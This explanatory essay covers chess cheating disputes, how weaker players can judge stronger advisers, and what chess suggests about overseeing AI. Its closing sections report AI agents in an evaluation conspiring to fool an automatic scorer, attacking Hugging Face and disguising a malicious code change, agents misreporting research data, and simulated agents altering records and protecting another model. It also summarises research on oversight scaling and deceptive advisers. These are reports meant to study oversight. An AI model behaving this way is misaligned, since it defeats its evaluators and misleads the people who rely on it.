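### Kramnik's public accusations

Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion, began posting statistics about named players on social media in 2023. Most of the statistics were about Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly event for titled players. In May 2024 he published a list of twelve leading players under a heading that included the words "Cheating Tuesdays". In other posts he mentioned the Czech grandmaster David Navara and repeatedly questioned the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, a popular teacher and streamer.

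Kramnik told the FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission that he had accused nobody, including Navara. He said he had published accurate figures and asked for investigations, that Chess.com and FIDE had ignored him, and that he had been defending himself against insults.

The majority rejected this defence in its ruling of 3 July 2026, holding that an accusation need not state outright that someone cheated. Repeatedly linking named players to suspicious results and inviting readers to draw conclusions can amount to an accusation. The majority found that his analysis did not justify going public, even if it justified a private inquiry. The judges also held that an accusation can be unjustified even if it turns out to be true, because it must be judged on the evidence the accuser had.

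The Fair Play Commission had asked experts to examine the suspicions. Regan found no evidence of cheating in the Titled Tuesday games of Naroditsky or Hikaru Nakamura. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, applied Kramnik's own parameters to Chess.com's 50 best blitz players and found that their streaks were within normal variation.

A long winning streak is less surprising than it looks when a strong player meets much weaker opponents. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.91 per game. If there are no draws and each game is independent, the chance of winning the next 20 games is 0.91^20, or about 15 percent. Over 1,000 such games, the player should have about 13 separate streaks of at least 20 wins, including about two of at least 40.

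Kramnik had not fully disclosed his method and had refused to answer the investigators' questions, so the experts had to work from fragments. Keeping the method secret also made it impossible for him to show that it worked, though the judges did not rule that it was wrong. He also said he looked for "overperforming streaks", not just wins. The experts' findings are therefore good evidence about the games they tested, but weaker evidence about everything his method might do.

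The panel found Kramnik guilty on eight of eleven charges. It was unanimous only on bullying and on failing to act as a role model. The chairman, Khaled Arfa, dissented from the two-to-one vote on reckless accusations. He argued that publishing statistics is not an accusation and compared the case to Carlsen's withdrawal. He also thought Kramnik had reasonable grounds, since Fabiano Caruana had complained publicly about cheating in Titled Tuesday and Alireza Firouzja had voiced suspicions about Naroditsky.

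The dissent is right that the line between statistics and an accusation is hard to draw. Its second argument is weaker, because Caruana's complaint about an event does not show that any particular player cheated. Firouzja did suspect a particular player, but his suspicion was another expert's impression, and the question was whether such impressions were well founded.

The Fair Play Commission asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine, but the judges decided that the code did not allow both for the same offence. They banned Kramnik for two years and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community. The second year of the ban is suspended provided that he commits no further offence during a three-year probation. The active part of the ban is one year, half as long as Shevchenko's.

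The case also exposed problems with FIDE's complaint. The management board filed it in November 2025, about posts dating back to 2023, and the judges took the delay as a sign that FIDE had not previously considered the matter urgent. Much of the complaint cited evidence only through web links, which can change or disappear, and the judges set aside material they did not consider reliable enough.

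Naroditsky died in October 2025 at the age of 29. A toxicology report found that his death was accidental, according to ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026). He had said the allegations had taken a toll on him. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death in its report without implying that the accusations caused it, and the ruling did not find that they had. Navara said he had suffered severe distress and a 68-point fall in his rating. Kramnik denied responsibility for either man's distress.

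Kramnik appealed within a week, alleging repeated procedural violations (Aleshin, *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*, 2026). He then took the case to CAS, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026 (RIA Novosti, *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*, 2026). He has also announced a claim against FIDE in a Lausanne court for about $675,000 in damages. The ruling may therefore not be final on either the ban or the definition of an accusation.

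### Searches, broadcast delays and cameras

Physical evidence helped settle several of these cases, so searches look like the most useful precaution. Officials can check players with metal detectors or scanners, ban phones from the playing hall and watch how often someone leaves the board. FIDE's rules also mention less obvious objects such as pens, watches and smart glasses. A device found on a player is evidence of a breach regardless of the player's rating, opening preparation or form that week.

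Searches take some of honest players' time and privacy. If one official spends 30 seconds on each of 100 players, the last player waits about 50 minutes, so a large event needs several officials or random checks. A search is unlikely to get an innocent player convicted, but refusing one can. FIDE counts refusal as a violation, and the Fair Play Commission described one player's 12-month ban as punishment for declining a scan. Without such a rule, anyone with something to hide could refuse. But the rule is fair only if players know about it beforehand and the search is respectful.

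A search that finds nothing is some evidence of innocence. If searches find a device on four out of five cheats, a clean search cuts the odds that a player cheated to a fifth of what they were. But a clean search should not end an investigation. The search of Ivanov in Zadar, for example, found nothing, but his statistics remained extraordinary.

Broadcast delays keep outsiders from seeing the current position. The organisers of the Sinquefield Cup added a 15-minute delay after Carlsen withdrew. At a typical pace of three minutes a move, an outsider sees a position about five moves old. This would have obstructed the scheme in Feller's case, where the person with the engine followed the games from another country. It would not stop a player from using a phone in a restroom. A delay barely affects the players, so it seems worth using even if it prevents very few cases. The drawback is mostly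 for spectators and commentators, who no longer see the game live.

Officials cannot search an online player's room, so serious events may require players to keep a camera and microphone on and share their screen. This makes some kinds of help harder to use and gives investigators a recording to check. It also lets strangers see into players' homes, and honest players can come under suspicion when a camera fails or a connection drops. FIDE can penalize a technical fault but sensibly does not presume cheating from the fault alone. If the statistical evidence in an online case is insufficient, FIDE can still act on video, expert opinion and other circumstances, which gives the people who interpret the recording a lot of influence.

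### Closed accounts and identity checks

Most sanctions for cheating in chess are account closures rather than FIDE bans. Chess.com closes more than 100,000 accounts a month. FIDE's full procedure could never handle that many cases, because Shevchenko's case alone took more than ten months even though he confessed in the first two weeks.

The site can close an account quickly and at little expense, but if even one closure in 100 were a mistake, it would wrongly punish about 1,000 people a month. For most users the penalty is mild. They might lose a rating and a game history, but a professional could lose income and a reputation. It therefore makes sense to require more evidence before closing a professional's account, particularly if the closure will become public.

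Closing an account also does not stop its owner from opening another. Identity checks, proposed in September 2026, would make this harder by tying an account to a real person. They would also help against people who play under someone else's name, which FIDE's regulations count as cheating. But they would not detect a verified player using an engine.

Identity checks would require honest users to trust a company with their documents, and might shut out children and people without suitable papers. The checks would also make mistakes more serious, because someone whose account the site wrongly closed could no longer start again under a new name. Limiting the checks to titled players and events with prizes would avoid most of these problems and still cover the games in which cheating does the most damage. Even these limited checks would be a good reason to introduce independent appeals at the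 same time.

### How reliable expert suspicion has been

Grandmasters often say they can sense when an opponent is getting help, but nobody has a good measure of how often they are right. The famous cases are a poor guide because the press reports suspicions that lead to a confession, while mistaken ones usually stay private.

In the cases above, suspicions based on behaviour held up best. Shevchenko's opponents and the officials could point to his visits to a particular cubicle, and a search could confirm or refute the suspicion within minutes. Suspicions based on results or on the feel of a game have held up less well. Investigators found no evidence for Carlsen's suspicion about his game or for Kramnik's about Nakamura and Naroditsky. Ivanov is a partial exception, since his opponents were suspicious of his moves and the statistics supported their suspicion. These few cases suggest a pattern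 but can't establish it, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove that a suspicion was wrong.

Even a very good judge would accuse many innocent people, because so few players cheat. Suppose a grandmaster suspects 90 percent of cheats and 5 percent of honest players. Among 10,000 online players, 100 of whom cheat, he would suspect 90 cheats and 495 honest players, so about 15 percent of his suspicions would be right. Among 10,000 over-the-board players, two of whom cheat, he would suspect about 500 people, and at most two of them would be guilty.

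Losing probably makes this worse, because a player who has just lost to someone rated far below him is upset and has studied that one game closely without seeing the opponent's ordinary games. After a public scandal, he may also start to see signs of cheating everywhere. Naroditsky said people assumed the worst of him whenever he started doing well.

A proper test of whether grandmasters can detect cheating would give them a set of games, some played with engine help under controlled conditions, and ask how confident they were that each player had cheated. Researchers could then count the cheats the grandmasters missed and the honest players they suspected. They could also check whether the grandmasters did better than a simple measure of how often a player's moves match an engine's, and whether hearing a rumour about a player beforehand made their judgements less accurate.

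Until someone runs such a test, a grandmaster's suspicion is best treated as a reason to check privately. If the suspicion is wrong, an arbiter's scan before the next round takes only a minute of the player's time, whereas no scan or z-score can fully undo the damage of an accusation posted to thousands of followers.

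## Whether a weaker player can check a stronger adviser

Someone who oversees a chess engine, unlike a player who secretly copies its moves, needs to understand them at least well enough to notice a bad one. The overseer usually receives a recommended move, the line of play that the engine expects to follow, and a score. The line is the easiest to check, because a weaker player can go through it on a board and look for mistakes. If it ends in checkmate, the player can confirm the result from the rules of chess. But if it ends in a position that the engine scores at +0.6, the player can't judge that position any better than the original one.

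### A forced mate and a quiet bishop move

Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on c4 and a knight on f7. Black has a king on g8, a rook on e8, and pawns on g7 and h7. An engine reports mate in three, starting with 1.Nh6+. The knight gives check from h6, and its move also opens the queen's diagonal to the king. No single block or capture can stop both checks, so the king has to move, and only f8 and h8 are available.

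After 1...Kf8, 2.Qf7 is mate. The knight protects the queen, the queen covers e7 and g8, and Black's own rook and pawn occupy the other squares. After 1...Kh8, White gives up the queen with 2.Qg8+. The knight protects the queen here too, so the king can't take it and Black must play 2...Rxg8. Then 3.Nf7 is mate, because Black's own pieces surround the king and none of them can capture the knight.

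A club player who could not have found the queen sacrifice can confirm all this in a few minutes, whatever the engine's rating. The proof is short because White's checks leave Black so few replies. The verifier needs only one good move for White in each position but must consider every legal reply by Black. If Black had 30 replies to each of the first four moves of a mate in five, a full verification would cover 30^4, or 810,000, lines. A strong player could dismiss most of them at a glance, but the result would then depend on that player's judgement.

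*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a move that is much harder to check. The researchers showed a grandmaster a position in which he chose 9.Be3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero preferred 9.Bg5, although in its main line Black attacks the bishop with 9...h6 and it retreats to e3 on the next move. Black then castles, and exchanges on d4 bring White's queen to that square. Black plays 12...Ng4, which exposes the queen to a bishop. White takes the knight instead of moving the queen, Black takes the queen, and White recaptures.

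White has now given up a queen, worth nine pawns, for a knight and a bishop, worth six. AlphaZero still rates White's position as better, because the detour drew a black pawn to h6, where it weakens the king's defences. Schut and colleagues say that White would be losing if that pawn were not on h6. A weaker player can confirm that the moves are legal and that White is behind in material, but not that one pawn move makes up for the lost material. Black could also have played differently. If Black had two sensible choices at each of its five turns, there would be 32 lines, and someone would have to judge the position at the end of each.

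Experts can also mistake a move like this for an error. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalls the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. It shocked Go players so much that they thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move was brilliant, but an overseer with a veto might well have blocked it.

### What an engine's score leaves out

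An engine's score assumes that both sides will go on playing about as well as the engine. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tries to measure how hard it would be for a person to do so. For each move in the engine's main line, he takes the gap in centipawns between the best move and the second-best. A player's resolution is roughly the size of gap that the player can notice. He sets it at 10 centipawns for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners, and calculates

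chance of finding the best move = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/resolution))

Barthelemy multiplies these chances over eight half-moves, four by each side, because a player looking ahead must also predict the opponent's replies. The variation entropy is the negative base-2 logarithm of the product, measured in bits. Each halving of the chance adds one bit, so an entropy of 4 means a 1 in 16 chance of finding the whole line. He uses 4 bits as a rough limit on what people can handle comfortably.

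The table applies his formula to two invented lines.

| Player | Every gap is 50 centipawns | Every gap is 10 centipawns |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 95% chance (0.1 bits) | 8% chance (3.6 bits) |
| Intermediate | 8% chance (3.6 bits) | 0.8% chance (6.9 bits) |
| Beginner | 2% chance (5.5 bits) | 0.6% chance (7.4 bits) |

The engine could score both positions at +0.8. An expert would probably find the first line, but a beginner would almost certainly make a mistake in it.

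Barthelemy calculated the entropy for about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. Around 64 percent of the positions were within one pawn of equality. For experts, lines above 4 bits were most common in these positions. For beginners, average entropy stayed between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game. He concludes that engine scores often have limited practical value for people and should come with an indication of difficulty.

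The conclusion is plausible, but these figures come from a model, not from watching people try to find the moves. The games were by elite players, and the "beginners" are represented only by a different number in the formula. The measure also counts many harmless choices as difficult. If the two best moves are equal at every step, the entropy reaches its maximum of 8 bits, yet a player who picks the second one each time is no worse off. High entropy therefore means that a person is unlikely to reproduce the engine's line, but not necessarily that they are likely to lose the advantage. A better measure would also include how much each wrong choice worsens the player's position.

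Some experimental evidence supports the idea that the best move may not be the best advice. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) compared the engine's best move with moves chosen using a model of how people are likely to continue. When help was rare, the moves chosen using the model led to better results, especially for low- and mid-skill players. This advantage shrank as help became more frequent, because the player had to handle fewer of the resulting positions alone. The human experiment assumed that people would follow every recommendation exactly, so it does not show whether they can recognise a bad one.

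### Telling good advice from bad

*When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) tested whether players can recognise bad advice. The researchers recruited 102 players at tournaments in Lebanon and gave each 20 positions from past games. The players had to choose the correct evaluation from four options: a small or large advantage for White or Black. After a round of ten positions, they saw an adviser's answers to the same ten and could change their own.

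One adviser was an International Master rated 2335, who was right 75 percent of the time. The other was an unrated casual player, who was right 15 percent of the time, less than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Some participants knew which adviser they had, while others knew only that the two were equally likely. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer when it differed from their own.

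| Adviser | Lower-rated half | Higher-rated half |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be the master | 39% | 43% |
| Known to be the casual player | 14% | 10% |
| Not identified | 27% | 15% |

Players clearly responded to the adviser's reputation. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players could tell good advice from bad when they didn't know who the adviser was.

They also trusted the master too little. Across both conditions, his advice raised the share of correct answers from 33 to 43 percent among the lower-rated half of players and from 41 to 51 percent among the higher-rated half. Players who always copied him would have scored 75 percent.

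A player who always copied the adviser, without knowing which one it was, would have been right 45 percent of the time on average, slightly more often than either group was alone. A player who could recognise the master, copy him and ignore the casual player would have scored about 58 percent in the higher-rated half and 53 percent in the lower-rated half. Telling the advisers apart would therefore have added roughly 8 to 13 percentage points over always copying.

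Players can try to tell a good adviser from a bad one by how often each agrees with their own answers. This works poorly for weak players, because when their own answers are mostly wrong, a good adviser disagrees with them nearly as often as a bad one does. Before seeing any advice, the lower-rated half had agreed with the master on about 3.4 positions in ten and with the casual player on 2.8. For the higher-rated half, the figures were 4.2 and 2.7.

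The experiment made checking difficult. Players had four minutes to review ten positions, or 24 seconds each, and saw only the advisers' answers, with no moves or reasons. The results therefore show how people treat an unexplained score from a stronger or weaker human. Players might have done better with more time and a line of moves to play through.

### Explanations that satisfy and explanations that teach

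An adviser can also give reasons. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, turned Stockfish's evaluation into short sentences for people playing endgames. Stockfish's evaluation was still hand-written then, and their program put into words the factors that contributed most to a move, such as king safety. A second version added expert knowledge, such as pointing out a checkmate. In a study over several days, people who received these fuller reasons played significantly better than people who received none.

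An adviser can easily give reasons that sound right but contain no information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, recruited online workers and taught them forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and pins (attacks on a piece that can't safely move away). After a wrong answer, everyone saw the best move. One group saw only the move, a second also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third also saw a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

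The participants then solved new puzzles alone, and their scores depended on speed and the number of moves they needed. The group with useful explanations averaged 0.129, compared with 0.102 for the group with empty ones. A two-move puzzle solved without errors scores 0.129 if it takes 30 seconds and 0.102 if it takes 48. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the group with no explanations scored 0.110, which was not significantly different from the group with useful ones. The analysis left out 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes, which could have affected the comparison.

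The participants' opinions are more relevant to oversight. The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or in how much they thought the explanations explained. Beginners who cannot tell an empty reason from a useful one are unlikely to do better with a reason made up to mislead them, but Shymanski and colleagues didn't test this, because the recommended moves were always correct. Good explanations can clearly help people use good advice, but neither study shows that they also help people reject bad advice.

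Accurate advice can also make people check less. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment in which about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them titled, played full games. At critical moments, the program showed them the best move, alerted them only that the moment was important, or gave no help. Seeing the best move improved that decision the most, but players who had seen it made more mistakes and took longer on the following moves. One admitted they had "just trusted" the recommendations "without calculating".

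The alert alone improved both the immediate decision and the moves that followed. It gave expert players more than 70 percent of the benefit of seeing the move, while weaker players gained less from it. Players who get only an alert must do their own analysis, so it helps only those who can. Here too the advice was accurate, so players who accepted it without thinking did not make a worse move as a result.

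### Advisers who try to make the player lose

*Deception Chess* reports on the first game, from November 2023, in an informal experiment on the forum LessWrong. A player rated roughly 800 to 900 on the US scale faced a computer opponent with an estimated rating of 1200 to 1300. Three stronger players, the best of them rated about 1500 to 1600, discussed each move with the player in a group chat. One was honest, and the other two were trying to make the player lose.

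The player won. The advice probably helped, since the Elo formula gives a player rated 850 an expected score of 0.09 against a computer rated 1250. But all the ratings are guesses, and the computer gave away several pawns. Despite winning, the player thought one of the liars was 70 percent likely to be the honest adviser.

The dishonest adviser in that game had earned trust mostly by recommending good moves. He planned to do the damage later, but the game ended before he could. He warned that the honest adviser's queen move might get the queen trapped. He thought he had invented this danger, but an engine later showed that it was real. Near the end, the honest adviser suggested a pawn move that would have led to a simple win, and the player rejected it because it looked like a trick.

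The player had concentrated on judging moves rather than people, trying to avoid risky positions and giving extra weight to moves that all three advisers supported. Judging the suggestions was much easier, the player found, than thinking of good moves alone. This fits the idea that checking a move is easier than finding one, at least across a gap of several hundred rating points and with a forgiving opponent.

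But a newcomer to chess lost the second game while taking advice from three players rated about 1900 online, again one honest and two dishonest. On move 22, one of the liars suggested capturing a piece in the corner. The honest adviser called it a horrible blunder, but time was short and the player captured immediately. White took his queen on the next move and gave checkmate eleven moves later. The player said afterwards that he had been sure the honest adviser was lying.

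The first player won despite misidentifying the honest adviser. The second recognised a liar but still lost, after a mistake that checking one move ahead would have exposed. Recognising a dishonest adviser and choosing a good move are partly separate skills. However, the organiser ran only these two games, and neither player played a comparison game with only honest advisers.

In a related exercise with a deeper deception, a chess player wrote arguments for two fictional advisers who recommended different pawn moves. One move gave White an advantage of about two pawns, and the other a disadvantage of about the same size. A volunteer rated about 1450 online questioned both advisers at length, then chose the losing move with 75 percent confidence. He had overlooked a pawn capture, and even after following the line for six moves with an engine, he couldn't see why Black was winning. The same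 person wrote for both advisers, so their answers may have been less independent than those of two real advisers.

Researchers have studied similar arrangements with AI models as both advisers and judges. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that weak judges did slightly better with consultancy than with debate when the adviser had chosen the right answer, but much worse when it had chosen the wrong one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that consultancy can look worse in such comparisons than it really is if researchers make the adviser defend an answer it would not have chosen.

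In chess, a second adviser is most useful when it can refute the first with a short forced line. If one adviser says that a capture is safe and the other shows that it loses the queen on the next move, even a beginner can decide between them. In a quiet position, both advisers can offer plausible plans, and a weaker player may have no way to choose.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

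One could try to teach people enough to follow the stronger player's thinking instead of helping them judge single moves. Schut and colleagues tried this with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero's search had chosen one line and rejected others. Its neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. They looked for a small set of weights that made the weighted sum of these numbers higher at every step of the chosen line than at the matching step of the rejected ones. They treated each such set as a possible concept, a piece of knowledge that might explain AlphaZero's plan.

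Many of these concepts were useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version on a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. If it improved, they considered the concept teachable. Requiring that the earlier version not already know the concept removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers also removed concepts that patterns from human games described at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games, which eliminated 27.1 percent of the remainder.

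Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
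| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper lists a gain of 6 points for the fourth grandmaster, but its own counts give 9. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts once, eight rises, three ties and two falls that average 0.85 imply a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But no comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, so the grandmasters may have learned only that the natural-looking move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and call the study a proof of concept.

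The experiment shows that the very best humans may be able to learn some of a stronger player's ideas. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because AlphaZero's move was the correct answer by definition, so a grandmaster who learned to imitate its mistakes would also have scored higher. A test of whether the lessons helped grandmasters check AlphaZero would have to include positions where its choice was wrong and measure whether they objected to those choices more often after the training than before.

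### Oversight as a function of an Elo gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) use Elo ratings to model the general problem. They call the overseer the "Guard" and the system that tries to get past it the "Houdini". Each AI model has one rating for general ability and a separate rating for how well it plays each role in a particular oversight game. The ordinary Elo formula then gives the Guard's chance of winning from the two players' ratings in that game, not their ratings for general ability.

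Engels and colleagues assume that below some level of general ability, a model plays the game so badly that small improvements in that ability make no difference. Above that level, they assume its rating in the game rises linearly with general ability until it plays as well as the game allows.

The slope of the line determines how much a gap in general ability matters. Suppose the Houdini and the Guard are evenly matched when their general ability is equal, and the Houdini then gains 400 points of general ability. If the slope is one, its rating in the game also rises by 400 points, and the Guard's chance of winning falls to 9 percent. If the slope is a quarter, its rating rises by only 100 points, and the Guard still wins 36 percent of the time.

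Past a modest level, extra skill doesn't help a player check the forced mate, since a club player and a world champion can both confirm it. Most players are probably still far too weak to check the bishop move to g5, and a few more rating points would make no difference.

Engels and colleagues also study nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game when both sides are equally able, and the final target is 400 points more able than the first Guard. Checking the target directly succeeds 50 percent of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 percent of the time and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the overall chance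 falls to 52 percent, because the added chances to fail outweigh the greater safety of each step.

They measured ratings for AI models in four games and used them to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
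| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The wide range supports the idea that the task matters as much as the gap in ability. The percentages don't apply to chess players, because all the participants were language models and the measure of general ability came from a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots. The games are also simplified. In Backdoor Code, for example, stronger models won more often because their faulty programs were more likely to work as intended, not because they hid the faults better.

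### Fortresses

People can sometimes correct an engine even when they would lose every game to it. The classic example is a fortress, a position in which one side can hold a draw despite having much less material. In a simple fortress, White has a king, a bishop that moves on light squares and a pawn on the h-file, and Black has only a king, on h8. White is ahead by the equivalent of four pawns. But the pawn has to promote on h8, a dark square that the bishop can't attack. Black moves the king back and forth around the corner, and if White takes away its last free square, the game is a draw by stalemate.

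A person can understand this from one fact about the bishop. A move-by-move search finds only a long series of positions in which White is still four pawns ahead. Endgame tablebases give engines the right answer here because so few pieces remain. Larger fortresses, with locked pawns across the board, are harder. An engine may report an advantage of several pawns even though the stronger side cannot break through.

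An overseer can test such a suspicion by letting the engine play both sides. If the score stays at +3 for dozens of moves while neither side makes progress, that is a good sign of a fortress. The overseer's general argument for a fortress also needs checking, because one overlooked pawn advance or piece sacrifice may open the position. The engine can search for these exceptions.

Fortresses are a narrow exception, though, now that neural networks have removed most of the doubts players once had about engines' judgment of closed positions. Published fortresses are also selected from cases where the person was right. To know whether players should overrule an engine when they think they see a fortress, we would also need to count the times they were wrong.

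A weaker player would benefit if the engine indicated when its score was unreliable. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, notes that studies of people have covered confidence and reliance on advice, while similar work on chess programs is less developed. It suggests comparing a program's confidence with the quality of its decisions. An engine that warned of a possible fortress would show the player which positions might be worth checking.

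### How Stockfish's developers test changes

Stockfish's developers can't judge most of its moves. When one of them proposes a change to the program, the project plays the new version against the old one in thousands of fast games on volunteers' computers, rather than asking a grandmaster whether the new version's moves look better. The games start from varied openings, and each version plays both sides of each opening, so neither benefits from an easier position.

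Most changes that help are small, and detecting them takes many games. A gain of 2 Elo points raises the expected score from 0.500 to about 0.503. If half the games are draws, the standard deviation of a single result is 0.35, so the developers would need about 60,000 games for a 2-point gain to reach two standard errors. A gain of 44 points, the largest they measured for version 19 over version 18, would take only about 130 games.

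To save computing time, the project uses a sequential test, which updates the evidence as games finish and stops early when a change clearly succeeds or fails. The test compares how likely the results would be if the change added a specified number of Elo points with how likely they would be if it added nothing. For error rates of 5 percent, it accepts the change when the results are about 19 times as likely under the first assumption as under the second, and rejects it when the reverse is true.

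Some useless changes still pass by luck. Out of 1,000 useless changes, about 50 would pass one test with a 5 percent error rate, and two or three would also pass a second, independent test. The project normally repeats a successful test with more thinking time per move, which also checks that the gain holds in slower games.

This lets weak players supervise a very strong program because they never have to decide whether a particular move is good. The rules determine who won each game, and the results show which version is stronger. But it requires a result that everyone accepts and that the program can't tamper with. It also requires many trials that take few resources and in which losing does no harm, and test games that resemble the ones people care about. For example, a change might score well against the previous version by exploiting that version's weaknesses, yet not improve play against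 other engines.

The method also shows only which version wins more often overall, and a better version can still play a bad move in the position a player is trying to judge. A player could test two candidate moves in the same way, by letting an engine play a few hundred games from each, but the results would show which move works better for engines. If the winning plan needs a queen sacrifice and then twenty precise moves, the other move may be the better choice for a human player.

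## Which features of chess carry over to the oversight of AI systems

Stockfish's developers can supervise a program far stronger than themselves because the rules of chess settle every game and the program cannot change them. Arguments that use chess as a model for living with advanced AI usually depend on several features of this kind. Spelled out, the premises are:

1. Results are quick and undisputed, so bad advice soon costs games.
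2. The checking tool is trustworthy, because an engine has no stake in deceiving its user.
3. People keep their unaided skill, because tournaments forbid help.
4. Every move is on record.
5. Whoever hides the use of a machine is a person with a reputation to lose.

If all five features also held for AI systems that write software, do research or assist doctors, the chess record would be a good reason to expect people to stay competent and in control. Several incidents in 2026 make it possible to check whether they do. Most involved agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little or no human direction.

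### Results that come late or can be faked

A chess game ends within hours, and checkmate leaves no doubt about who won. Software comes closest to this, because a programmer can run automatic tests in seconds. But the tests cover only what their author thought of, and an AI agent with access to a computer may be able to interfere with them.

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring its models' hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a test program through one particular flaw, and an automatic scorer checks whether it succeeded. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents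 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Much of this traffic was about how to fool the scorer. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

METR did not see the agents find a general way to fool the scorer in the period it studied. But fooling the scorer is impossible in chess, because an engine told to win a drawn position can only play legal moves, so it draws. An agent with an impossible task and a networked computer has other options, and a clear definition of success gives it a specific target.

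Research results are harder to check than software because there is often no test for them. METR used AI agents to help with its own investigation. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for some time, and no final score would have exposed them.

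In medicine, the feedback can be one-sided. A doctor who removes a growth from a patient's bowel can have a laboratory examine it. If she overlooks one, she may not find out until years later, when it has become cancer, or she may never find out.

### Checkers that share the machine's weaknesses

Stockfish makes mistakes, but it doesn't adjust its evaluation to protect another engine, so officials can use it to grade a suspected cheater's moves without worrying about that kind of bias.

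Three METR investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. Most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (word fragments). Even if each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 32 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, at an estimated cost of $400,000.

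GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying about what it had read, but was not confident that it would have caught such a lie.

The investigators did notice that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents had approved it.

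A checking model could also deceive deliberately. In case studies of simulated deployments, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents that altered records, mislabelled a transcript or protected another model. These simulations are evidence that models can behave this way, but weak evidence of how often they do so in real work.

A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two checkers each miss one incident in ten. Both will miss only one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, but they may both miss nearly one in ten if the second is a copy of the first. Chess players can compare Stockfish with Leela Chess Zero, which was built by different people using a different method. In AI oversight, the nearest equivalent is a model from another developer, or a plain text search that needs no judgement.

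Hugging Face got an independent checker partly by accident. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own computers. It helped them reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They did not yet know which model had carried out the attack, so if they had used a commercial model for the analysis, it might have been the same one.

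### Doctors' unaided skill after AI arrived

Professional chess players must play without help in the games that decide their income, so their ratings soon show any loss of unaided skill. Most other professions don't regularly test people's unaided work in this way, so a similar loss could go unnoticed.

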